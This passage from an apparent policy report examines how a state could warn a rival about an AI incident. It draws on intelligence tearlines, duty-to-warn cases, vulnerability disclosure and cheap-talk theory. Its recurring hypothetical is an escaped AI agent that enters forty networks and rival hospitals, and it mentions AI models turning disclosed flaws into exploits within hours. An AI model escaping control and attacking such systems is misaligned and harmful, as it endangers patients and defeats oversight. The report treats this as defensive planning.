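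| An AI model can help a novice to make a weapon. | Restrict access to the model | Mostly. The recipient needs to know which model, but not what it told the novice. |

Whether the dangerous detail can be cut out can also depend on who receives the information. A health minister could have acted on the general finding about H5N1, but a laboratory examining dead poultry needed the list of mutations.

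A cut that passes the test can still be unsafe, so A should also ask a specialist who has not seen the full report to try to fill in the gaps. The redacted bird flu papers failed in roughly this way in Geneva. If she succeeds in an afternoon, B's specialists will too, and A will have lost some of B's trust without protecting the detail.

Cutting details can also make a warning harder to check. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the researchers got permission to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and suggests that this may have increased the risk in another way. Other scientists could not easily test the claim, even though the warning had seemed separable from the recipe. When government researchers later tested it,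 they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The H5N1 board had a milder version of this problem even with the full papers. Its members wrote in January 2012 that one of the altered viruses had remained highly dangerous, but by March most of them thought otherwise. A recipient with only a redacted warning would be even less likely to notice such a mistake.

The method behind many AI incidents becomes safer to release once there is a patch. Waiting would not have helped with bird flu, because there was no equivalent of a patch to protect the world's population, and the list of genetic changes would have been about as dangerous a year later. A technique that works against many AI models and has no known fix is closer to the bird flu case. Before that kind of incident happens, the two governments would need to choose the few people who may see the details and set the rules that bind them.

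## Do rivals act on warnings stripped of their sources?

The bird flu editors tried to remove a method for causing harm, whereas intelligence services more often have to remove details of how they learned about a threat. They do this routinely, sometimes in warnings to hostile governments. A few of these warnings have become public and give some evidence of how rivals respond to a claim when they can't see the basis for it.

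### How a tearline is made

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has rules for sharing intelligence without revealing its sources. Its Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, defines a tearline as the part of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational details. The name refers to a line across the page where a reader could tear off the lower part, which others may see.

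An agency that wants to control who else receives a threat report must normally attach a tearline when it issues the report. Anyone who needs a tearline for another report can ask for one, stating who will read it and why, and can suggest the wording. The agency that wrote the report must approve the text, and normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the United States. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head and finally to the Director of National Intelligence.

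The writer of a tearline may leave out things such as the source's identity, covert action, and information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, but she may not change the meaning. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and statements of probability to match those in the secret version, so she can't change "probably" to "certainly" to make up for the evidence she has removed. For some threats inside the United States, the tearline must also describe the source as "potentially credible" or its credibility as "undetermined", which tells the reader a little about the evidence without revealing it.

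ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), which the 2017 directive replaced, calls writing for release "proactive sanitization". While writing the report, the author plans a version that others can read. A censor who redacts a report has to start from text written for a different reader. Suppose a secret report by state A contains the sentence "Our implant in a telephone company in B recorded the agent connecting to a hospital at 14:12 on Tuesday." If a censor blacks out the first eight words, the exact time remains, and B's engineers can look for anything that could have recorded the connection at that moment. The black bar also shows them that there is something to find. An author writing for release would start from what the hospital has to do, and would leave out the exact time because the hospital doesn't need it.

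### A secret report, rewritten line by line

In the escaped-agent scenario, the company is A's best source. Suppose A's spies were also watching B's networks and saw the agent arrive. The table shows how A could turn their report, invented for this example, into a warning to B.

| Secret report | Releasable warning | What the change protects | What B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our implant in a telephone company in B recorded the agent connecting to three hospitals from 14:12 on Tuesday. | An AI agent from A has probably entered these three hospitals since Monday. | The implant | Any idea of how A knows. B also has to search an extra day of logs. |
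| A source in B's health ministry says that one of the hospitals has switched to paper records. | (Nothing) | The source, who could go to prison | A hint about which hospital needs help first, though B can telephone all three |
| The agent, an unreleased model, entered forty networks in nine hours. | The agent moves quickly. Treat connected systems as at risk. | The agent's capability | A way to estimate how many hours it has |
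| Intercepted emails show that B's response team has not noticed. | (Nothing) | A's access to the emails | Very little |
| An allied service has seen the same activity in its own country. | (Nothing, unless the ally agrees) | The ally's information, and its trust in A | The chance to compare notes with the ally's responders |
| We have moderate confidence that copies are still running in B. | A has moderate confidence that copies are still running in B. It will renew or cancel this warning within 48 hours. | Nothing. The confidence level has to stay the same. | Nothing |

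B's officials will still wonder how A knows what is happening inside B's hospitals. The 2017 directive suggests a way around this. When several reports contain similar information of similar credibility, the author should use the least secret one. If the company's logs list the same three hospitals, A can base the warning on the logs instead of its spies' reports.

### Who has to approve the release

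An American agency that has written a tearline still needs approval to send it to a foreign government. ODNI's Directive 403, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, assigns this decision to the agency's head or to disclosure officials with delegated authority. They must expect an identifiable benefit to the United States and judge that the recipient will probably protect the information and not use it against American interests. A rival will often fail this test. But in exceptional cases, officials can send intelligence to a recipient with weak safeguards if the benefits outweigh the probable damage.

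A warning to China might need higher-level approval, from the DNI. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* generally requires it for any release that would reveal intelligence about the recipient's own country or identify a source. If the United States were A, the first three lines of the table would probably need this approval, at least until someone rewrote them. ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination* also requires the DNI's approval, after consultation with the CIA and the State Department, to add a new country to an existing sharing arrangement.

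ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows an agency's head or a designated official to approve a release when a threat to life is imminent and the usual procedure would take too long. The agency must send as little as possible, protect its sources as far as it can, and get an assurance that the recipient will not pass the information on. It reports the decision afterwards.

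The rule's general wording covers any imminent threat to life, but its examples mention only Americans, allies, coalition partners and friendly forces or infrastructure. An official might therefore hesitate to share a warning about a threat to a hospital in Beijing. The 24-hour deadline for urgent tearlines has a similar gap, because it applies to threats to Americans and the United States. Washington could clarify both points before the incident channel opens.

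### The duty to warn

In July 2015, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper signed Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*. Under it, a US intelligence agency that has credible and specific information about an impending intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as threats to institutions, businesses and other places, so American officials don't have to decide each time whether an adversary deserves a warning.

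The principle predates the directive and goes back at least several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). An Associated Press overview in Newsday (2024) reports that the emphasis on sharing warnings grew after al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans.

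An agency can waive the duty for reasons such as these:

- The victim, or whoever protects them, already knows about the threat.
- The victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- There is a reasonable basis for believing that the victim is a terrorist, a direct supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal.
- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
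- The information came from a foreign partner, and a warning would unduly endanger that partner's personnel, sources or operations.
- There is no reasonable way to reach the victim.

The exception for sources and methods could excuse silence about almost any secret report. The directive limits this somewhat by requiring one senior officer to confirm that a threat qualifies and a different one to decide on any waiver. The agency has to record its reasons, and when in doubt it should warn unless someone can justify a waiver. Victims can't enforce these requirements in court.

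The agency can deliver the warning in person or by another verifiable means, or anonymously if nothing else would protect its people and sources. Another country can also carry the message. American messages to Iran usually go through intermediaries because the two governments have no direct diplomatic contact, according to CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024). An anonymous warning about an escaped AI agent would work badly, because B's responders need somebody to call with questions.

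It is also unclear whether the duty would cover such an agent. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised a similar question soon after the directive came out. The directive's definition of serious bodily injury includes any injury that creates a substantial risk of death, and does not mention intent. A failure of hospital computers could cause such injuries. But the threat has to be "directed at" a person or group, and nobody directed the escaped agent at the hospital's patients. American agencies could choose to treat the agent as covered, but a lawyer could easily argue that they don't have to.

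In July 2026 an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists still listed the 2012 tearline directive and the 2015 duty-to-warn directive, with no amendments to either. The index can't show whether officials have become more or less willing to warn adversaries since 2025.

### Boston, 2011

In March 2011 Russia's security service, the FSB, sent the FBI's representative in Moscow a memorandum about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, and his mother. The FBI acknowledged it on 9 March, according to an official review quoted in Musgrave's (2014) request for the correspondence, *FBI Legat-FSB communications re*. The memorandum called Tsarnaev "a follower of radical Islam" who had changed since 2010 and was preparing to join unspecified underground groups in Russia, according to the Irish Times' *Russia ‘withheld’ intelligence on Tsarnaev, report concludes*.

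An American task force checked government databases and interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, but found no evidence of terrorism, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Withheld Information on Boston Marathon Bombing Suspect, Report Says*. In April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon and killed three people.

The FSB's warning about Tsarnaev left out an intercepted telephone call in which he and his mother discussed jihad. Russia turned down several American requests for more information and shared the call only after the bombing. An official quoted in the Associated Press article *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack* said the withheld information could have made a difference. David Rubincam, the FBI's representative in Moscow from May 2011, told the Associated Press (2014) that Tsarnaev had been one of many leads from Russia, and that the Russians did not respond on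 some subjects.

The joint review by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, CIA, DOJ, and DHS (2014) put only part of the blame on Moscow. East Idaho News' *New Watchdog Report Raises More Questions About Boston Bombings* quotes its summary as finding that Tsarnaev's trip to Russia in early 2012, a year before the attack, "warranted further investigative action". The FSB had predicted that he would travel there.

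### St Petersburg, 2017

The clearest success is a tip the United States gave Russia in December 2017 about a planned attack in St Petersburg. Putin telephoned Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said the CIA's information had been enough to find and arrest people who were planning to attack Kazan Cathedral. Putin thanked the Americans again in 2019 for information that helped disrupt another attack in the city, according to the Washington Post. Little is publicly known about what either tip contained.

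### Kerman, January 2024

On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers attacked a ceremony in Kerman, Iran, marking the anniversary of the death of Qassem Soleimani, a general killed by an American drone. Reported death tolls range from 84 to at least 95. The Islamic State claimed responsibility.

CBS News reported that the United States had privately warned Iran a week before the ISIS attack in Kerman. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Secretly Warned Iran Before ISIS Kerman Attack* (2024), American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was timely and specific enough about the location to be useful. One of them said Iran had not replied. Iran Times' *US warned Iran of Kerman bomb* (2024) mentions other reports that the warning identified the anniversary gathering at Soleimani's tomb.

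Iran denied receiving a warning. In RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*, an unnamed Iranian security source says that even if Washington had sent one, it would only have wanted to "protect itself against Iran’s response". Outsiders still don't know whether Iran tightened security at the ceremony.

### Moscow, March 2024

On 6 March 2024 the CIA's station in Moscow privately warned Russian officials about a plot by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The Washington Post later reported that the Americans had named the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a possible target and mentioned plans to attack a synagogue. The next day the US embassy published a vaguer alert, quoted in DW's *Moscow* (2024), which advised people to avoid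 large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours.

Russia seems to have taken the warning seriously at first. On 7 March the FSB announced it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A fifteen-year-old who worked in the concert hall's cloakroom said staff had received instructions about a possible attack and that the hall had introduced stricter checks, including dogs.

On 19 March Putin told senior FSB officers that the Western warnings were "outright blackmail". Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. Russian media reported that specialised police units took more than an hour to arrive and then waited another half an hour before going in.

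Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said afterwards that the American information had been "too general". The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, made a similar complaint, according to the Kyiv Post. American officials disagreed but accepted that their information had not been perfect. *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, a New York Times report posted by MCAC, a Maryland state centre, says the warning named the right venue but suggested an attack within days.

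### Specificity, timing, trust and capacity

The table compares the cases and lists the two targets in the March 2024 warning separately, because Russia may have protected one and failed to protect the other.

| Warning | What it identified | Time before the attack | First known response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to US, 2011 | A suspect | Two years | Interviews and database checks | Three dead |
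| US to Russia, 2017 | Enough to find the suspects, according to the Kremlin | Arrests came first | Arrests | Plot stopped |
| US to Iran, before Kerman | A place and, reportedly, the occasion | About a week | Unknown | At least 84 dead |
| US to Russia, 2024 (synagogue) | A kind of target | None took place | The FSB announced that it had stopped a plot | Plot stopped, if it was the same one |
| US to Russia, 2024 (concert hall) | A venue and a group | 16 days | Apparently stricter checks | More than 140 dead |

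Vagueness alone doesn't explain the failures, because the Boston tip named a man and the Moscow warning named a building. It may matter more whether the recipient can use the details to end the threat. Police can arrest plotters they can find, but if they know only the venue, they have to guard it indefinitely. Naryshkin said the American warning was too general and had not let Russia fully identify the attackers. He had an obvious motive for calling it too general, but the difficulty in identifying the attackers does seem to be a real difference from St Petersburg.

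The Boston tip identified the right man but did not prevent the bombing, partly because the FBI found nothing to support it. The intercepted call was both the secret source and part of the evidence, so the FSB could not conceal the source without also withholding that evidence.

Timing probably mattered in Moscow. Some American officials speculated to the Washington Post that when no attack came in the days after 7 March, the Russian services assumed the information was wrong and relaxed. Public accounts don't show whether Washington ever told Moscow that the hall was still at risk. Two rules in Directive 209 would help. Tearlines for the American public alert system must state how long the warning applies, if the agency knows, and agencies must tell recipients when their view of a source changes. An AI notice should likewise have a date by which the sender will renew or cancel it, even if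 there is nothing new to report.

Trust is harder to assess. The FSB and the concert hall had apparently already acted on the CIA's warning when Putin dismissed it in a speech thirteen days later, so the speech doesn't show that Russia ignored the warning because it came from an enemy. A leader may need to publicly dismiss advice that his officials are following. But Putin also told the FSB that its most important work was in Ukraine, which probably discouraged it from continuing to guard the concert hall.

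Venezuela, like Russia, has doubted such a warning. Newsday reports that Hugo Chávez's government was "suspicious and incredulous" in 2004 when American officials told it about a plot to kill him. Newsday also cites Steven Hall, a retired American intelligence official, who wrote that Russians can see American offers of help against terrorism as naive and look for ways to exploit them.

A government can also believe a warning but lack the people to act on it. The war in Ukraine had occupied Russia's security services for more than two years, and the FBI had many Russian leads besides Tsarnaev.

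There are too few cases to separate these explanations, and several of the factors involved changed at once. Between 2017 and 2024, for example, Russia invaded Ukraine, which damaged its trust in Washington and its capacity to deal with other problems. However, in every case where the recipient's first response is known, it took some action. The missing sources seem to have mattered more later, when the recipient had to decide whether to keep pursuing a threat it could not confirm.

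This is fairly encouraging for the first notice about an escaped AI agent. If A lists the affected machines, B's engineers can check them within minutes without knowing how A made the list. A warning that the agent might return next month would be more like the Crocus City Hall warning, because B would have nothing to check and no obvious time to stop looking.

But the terrorism cases had the advantage that the Islamic State was an enemy of both the sender and the recipient, whereas in an AI incident A's own company would have built the agent. Even then, the Kremlin took the American warning as "proof" of US involvement in the attack, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024). PolitiFact (2024) rejected the same inference when it appeared on social media, since the United States also warns adversaries about plots it has nothing to do with. With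 an escaped agent, B would be right to think that somebody in A was involved, and might wonder whether the warning was part of an attack.

### What the public record leaves out

A successful warning often leaves nothing for the public to notice. If the recipient quietly arrests the plotters, neither government has much reason to mention a rival's help. After a massacre, however, journalists ask who knew in advance.

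This can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose the United States sends twenty warnings to its rivals, which stop fifteen of the attacks but publicly acknowledge American help with only two. The other five attacks go ahead, and journalists discover that the United States had warned of three of them. The public would know about five warnings, two of which had worked, so the success rate would look like 40% when it was really 75%. The real rate could also be lower than it looks if recipients exaggerate the plots they claim to have stopped.

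Much of what is known about the Kerman and Moscow warnings comes from anonymous American officials, who had reason to present their government as helpful and precise. Russian and Iranian officials had at least as much reason to say it hadn't been.

Warnings that agencies decided not to send are the least visible. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued for records on whether American agencies had met their duty to warn him. The institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* reports that the CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI refused to confirm or deny having such records. There is also no way to count how often an agency has learned of a threat to people in a rival state and kept quiet to protect a source.

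The United States and China could keep better records of the warnings they send each other. For each one, the sender could record whether it proved correct, and the recipient could record what it did in response. Their technical staff could compare the entries privately once a year. Recipients might not admit to ignoring a warning, but senders would at least learn which of their warnings had been too vague to use.

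## Do rivals exploit early warning of software flaws?

Russia and Iran could do little with the American warnings about terrorists except protect themselves. A warning about a software flaw is riskier to send, because the recipient can use the flaw to attack anyone who hasn't fixed it. Researchers and software makers have long sent such warnings to companies in rival states, and their experience gives some idea of what state B might do with an early notice from state A.

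### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between full disclosure and silence. The usual steps, as Mosk (2026) describes them in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, are roughly these:

1. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it privately, either to the software's maker or to an intermediary such as CERT/CC.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and reserves a number for it in an international catalogue.
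3. The maker prepares a fix. The finder commonly allows a fixed period for this, often 90 days, before making the details public.
4. The maker publishes the fix, usually with a short advisory.
5. Users install it, which can take months.

The deadline discourages the maker from putting off the repair. Until the fix is out, users are safe only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. Secrecy is easiest when one company can write the fix alone. A flaw in a processor is harder to keep secret, because computer makers, operating system developers and cloud companies may all have to change their products and test them together. Some of those companies are in rival states, and so are many of their customers.

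### Spectre and Meltdown

A Google researcher found two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in June 2017. An intruder could use them to take sensitive data from cloud computers. Intel worked on fixes with a small group of large companies and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news leaked and Intel disclosed them on 3 January.

Some Chinese companies knew about the Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws before the US government did. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, says that Lenovo had advance notice and that, according to a person familiar with the company, Alibaba did too. CyberScoop reported that a Senate committee later confirmed Huawei had also known. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and a White House official said the National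 Security Agency had not known about them. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, Senator John Thune says that IBM was the only company to report contacting the government beforehand, and that nobody had asked CERT/CC to help.

Intel said it had meant to tell the government, but the news came out first. Even if so, the government would have had at most six days' notice, whereas some companies had about six months. The department's first advisory linked to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and the department later told users to install patches instead. Earlier notice might have prevented this mistake.

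It is much less clear whether Beijing gained anything. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because the government routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo cited its non-disclosure agreement. Security researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

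Leaving the Chinese companies out would also have had drawbacks. Lenovo could advise its customers on the first day because it had already worked on the problem. Witnesses at the Senate hearing saw no good way to coordinate a major fix while keeping the Chinese government out of it, according to a summary of NextGov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*.

### China's 48-hour rule

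In 2018, outsiders could only guess whether Chinese companies told their government about flaws. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies doing business in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish details before there is a fix, unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates the flaw. Mosk adds that the rules bar them from sharing details with any foreign organisation except the maker, so a Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in American software can tell the American company but not CERT/CC.

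Regulators have enforced the reporting duty. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by a vast number of programs. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, infer that companies apparently have to report flaws they find in other people's products too. Chinese AI companies may feel the same pressure, since Z.ai has withdrawn a public ledger of flaws its model had found, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

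Cary and Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency centre. The partner organisations with access to CNCERT/CC's own database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

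This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence officers can obtain reports of flaws before there is a fix, but it doesn't show that they used a particular report in an attack. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm who can read everything in the industry ministry's database, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and it thought the new rules were the "likely" reason. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

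A should also be wary of expecting much in return. At least one foreign company that submitted flaws in its own products to the ministry's database said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in those products. Public entries on industrial control systems in CNCERT/CC's database fell from a few hundred a year between 2018 and 2020 to ten in 2022.

China also has grounds for suspicion. The United States does not force companies to report flaws to the government, but its agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. In 2017 Microsoft said that WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals, used code stolen from the NSA.

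### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so they can update their own products sooner. At least a dozen members are Chinese. Microsoft used to tell members about a patch at least 24 hours before releasing it, and could include code demonstrating the flaw.

In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking competition in Berlin. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint by 7 July. The company released a patch the next day, but the hackers got around it, so Microsoft issued a stronger one. The hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

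MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* says the attacks began hours after some MAPP members received details of the flaws. Microsoft investigated whether one of them had leaked the information. In *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, a spokesman says only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

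The timing is suspicious, but there are other explanations. Some people had known about the flaw since the competition two months earlier, and the hackers could have found it themselves. The 48-hour rule alone doesn't explain attacks that began within hours, because a member briefed the day before the patch could still have met the deadline after the patch was out.

| Case | What the public evidence shows | What people suspect |
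|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Lenovo and Huawei, and reportedly Alibaba, knew before the announcement. | The Chinese government knew too. |
| Microsoft's programme, 2012 | Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, and accused it of breaking its secrecy agreement. | Nothing more in these reports |
| Attacks on Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Hackers exploited the flaws in a global campaign. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group. | At least two Chinese members leaked the details. |
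| Reports under the 2021 rules | They reach a database that an intelligence office can use. | Intelligence officers pass the best flaws to hackers. |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Attacks began the day before the patch. | A member leaked the details. |

None of these cases has public proof that a private warning passed from a Chinese company to its government and then led to an attack. Microsoft still stopped sending demonstration code in July 2025 to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those members now get "a more general written description", and only when Microsoft releases the patch.

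This seems a reasonable response to a suspicion. The Chinese members can still protect their customers, though they start later and with less information. Cary, by then a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, welcomed the change because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. A secrecy agreement is also weak protection when members have other interests. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that one member, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company.

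### How soon attacks follow a patch

A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and machines stay vulnerable until their owners install it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a British government finding from 2023 that criminals could usually get a working exploit less than a week after a patch was released, while 10% of devices might still lack the patch four months later.

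Attacks now seem to come much sooner. Google's security company Mandiant put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

Defenders may still have time to act after a typical patch, even if the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after their patches, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The average is minus 7 days, but defenders had three days to act on nine of the ten flaws.

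*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a different dataset, in which the median time from disclosure to the first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Some of the dataset's sources are collections of published exploit code, so an "exploit" is not always an attack. Dates of real attacks are also unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found that most of the exploitation dates only showed when a catalogue had listed the flaw. Only 590 had any dated evidence of a patch.

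These figures also don't show how much of the change is due to AI. *Certifying Ghosts* says its data can't prove that AI is the cause, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The sceptical paper *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says that known flaws and slow patching remain central to most break-ins that companies see.

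The most direct evidence about AI comes from a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Today reports that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours rather than weeks. Digital Today also describes two real attacks, 20 hours and 9 hours 41 minutes after disclosure, but does not say whether the attackers used AI.

In Mosk's data, attackers exploited only about 1% of flaws within three months of publication, but a hospital can't know in advance which flaws those will be.

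### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a longer head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations at the launch and roughly 150 more in June, but said it would not make the model generally available.

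Glasswing resembles an example that O'Brien and colleagues worked through in 2024, in which the US government and AI developers use a newly discovered hacking ability to protect critical infrastructure. In Glasswing, however, a company, Anthropic, chose the defenders. Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

Mosk compared 13 American organisations that had access with 267 Chinese companies that did not. The American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the American organisations' flaws within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The extra disclosures therefore do not seem to have helped attackers, although the numbers are too small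 to rule out a moderate change. Mosk treats the fall in the share of flaws exploited as only suggestive.

One criticism of the restricted release is that hospitals in B run software from companies that have to search for flaws with weaker tools. Mosk notes that the release makes software security unequal between countries. It may also harm the countries that have access, because attackers build large networks of infected routers and cameras, some from the Chinese makers in Mosk's data, and can use them against targets in any country.

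A defender of the restriction can answer that giving a model only to software companies doesn't make it safe if it can both find flaws and write exploits for them. A Chinese company that used Mythos to find a flaw would have to tell the ministry within two days. The rest of the world also gets some of the benefit without the model. Fixes to open-source software are available to everyone, including hospitals in B. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked on the American partners' software began reporting more flaws in other companies' products, including Chinese ones, although only a few researchers account for the Chinese result.

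The restriction may not matter for long. Mosk cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that leading Chinese models perform on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, Chinese defenders will have comparable tools within months, and so will attackers. The reply is therefore strongest when the restriction is short and partners use it to fix as many flaws as they can. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of which they had not yet disclosed, so they may have been finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

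### A head start of hours

Defenders can have a head start of weeks or months before a patch comes out, if the flaw stays secret. After that, they should plan on having less than a day if the flaw is one attackers want. Many will get longer, but a hospital can't safely rely on that. If attackers are already using the flaw, defenders have no head start.

This makes the patch's release date the most important one for A in deciding what to tell B. Suppose A's company learns from its agent's logs about a flaw that nobody else seems to have noticed. If A tells B's government before the patch is released, B's intelligence service could have weeks to use the flaw against A's hospitals, which can't fix it yet. Once the patch is out, a written description adds much less to what B's specialists can work out for themselves. A should therefore normally tell the software's maker first and B's government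 when the patch is released.

If A tells a maker in China about a flaw, the Chinese government will also learn of it within 48 hours. A may have to accept this because only the maker can write the fix, but A should first protect its own machines as well as it can.

The notice to B should also go out at the same time as the patch, already translated and with detection rules attached. Under Microsoft's old arrangement, members with 24 hours' notice would have been ready for an attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. Under the new one, Chinese members start work at the same time as the attackers, and a notice delayed overnight for translation might arrive too late.

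In the escaped-agent scenario, A can't wait for a patch, because the agent is already using the flaw inside B's hospitals. Besides listing the affected machines, A may have to tell B at once which product to disconnect, and even naming the product is risky. Mosk says that Mythos Preview needs only a short instruction and access to a program to look for flaws in it, so once B's specialists have a similar model, the name would probably help them a lot in finding the flaw. By the time A sends the name to B, it should make sure that its own hospitals have disconnected the product, or at least know that they need to.

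## Can a rival's incident notice be believed?

If state A tells state B to disconnect a product that B's hospitals rely on, B has to decide whether the product is really dangerous or A just wants the hospitals offline. A dishonest government could misuse an incident channel in several ways.

| How A could misuse a notice | Who gains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse a deliberate attack as an accident | A's spies or armed forces, who avoid retaliation | B's logs, if the agent went straight to valuable targets, or hidden access that A left off its list |
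| Raise a false alarm so that B halts work | A's AI companies, which carry on while B's stop | B's engineers cannot reproduce the failure, and A's companies have not stopped either |
| Advertise strength | A's government, which looks more formidable, and the company that built the agent | Boasts that no defender needs, or B's logs if they show a slower and clumsier agent |
| Draw out questions that show what B knows | A's intelligence service, which learns what B can detect | Notices that are repeatedly vague on the same point, though this is hard to prove |
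| Bury a serious incident in trivia | A's officials, who can later claim that they told B | A count of how many notices required B to do anything |

B can limit the last two by asking the same questions after every notice and requiring A to put anything urgent first. A false alarm is more tempting for A, since a two-week halt could cost B's companies far more than the notice cost A, but B can usually test the claim on its own systems before it stops work for long. The false excuse is the hardest to detect because most of the evidence about intent is inside A.

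### When words cost nothing

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines an American autonomous system malfunctioning in the South China Sea and the US military telling the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. Game theorists would call this cheap talk, because the US gives up nothing by sending the message and China can't verify it.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models cheap talk by a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different response than the receiver would choose. In the model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and these ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

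Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. B wants its response to match the severity, but A wants the response to be 10 points milder. If B believed exact scores, A would report an incident of 70 as 60, so B can't believe them. A can still report honestly if it can use only two words, "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. B responds to each word with the middle of its range, 35 or 85. For an incident of exactly 70, A would like a response of 60, which is halfway between the two. For a milder incident A prefers 35, and for a more severe one it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie.

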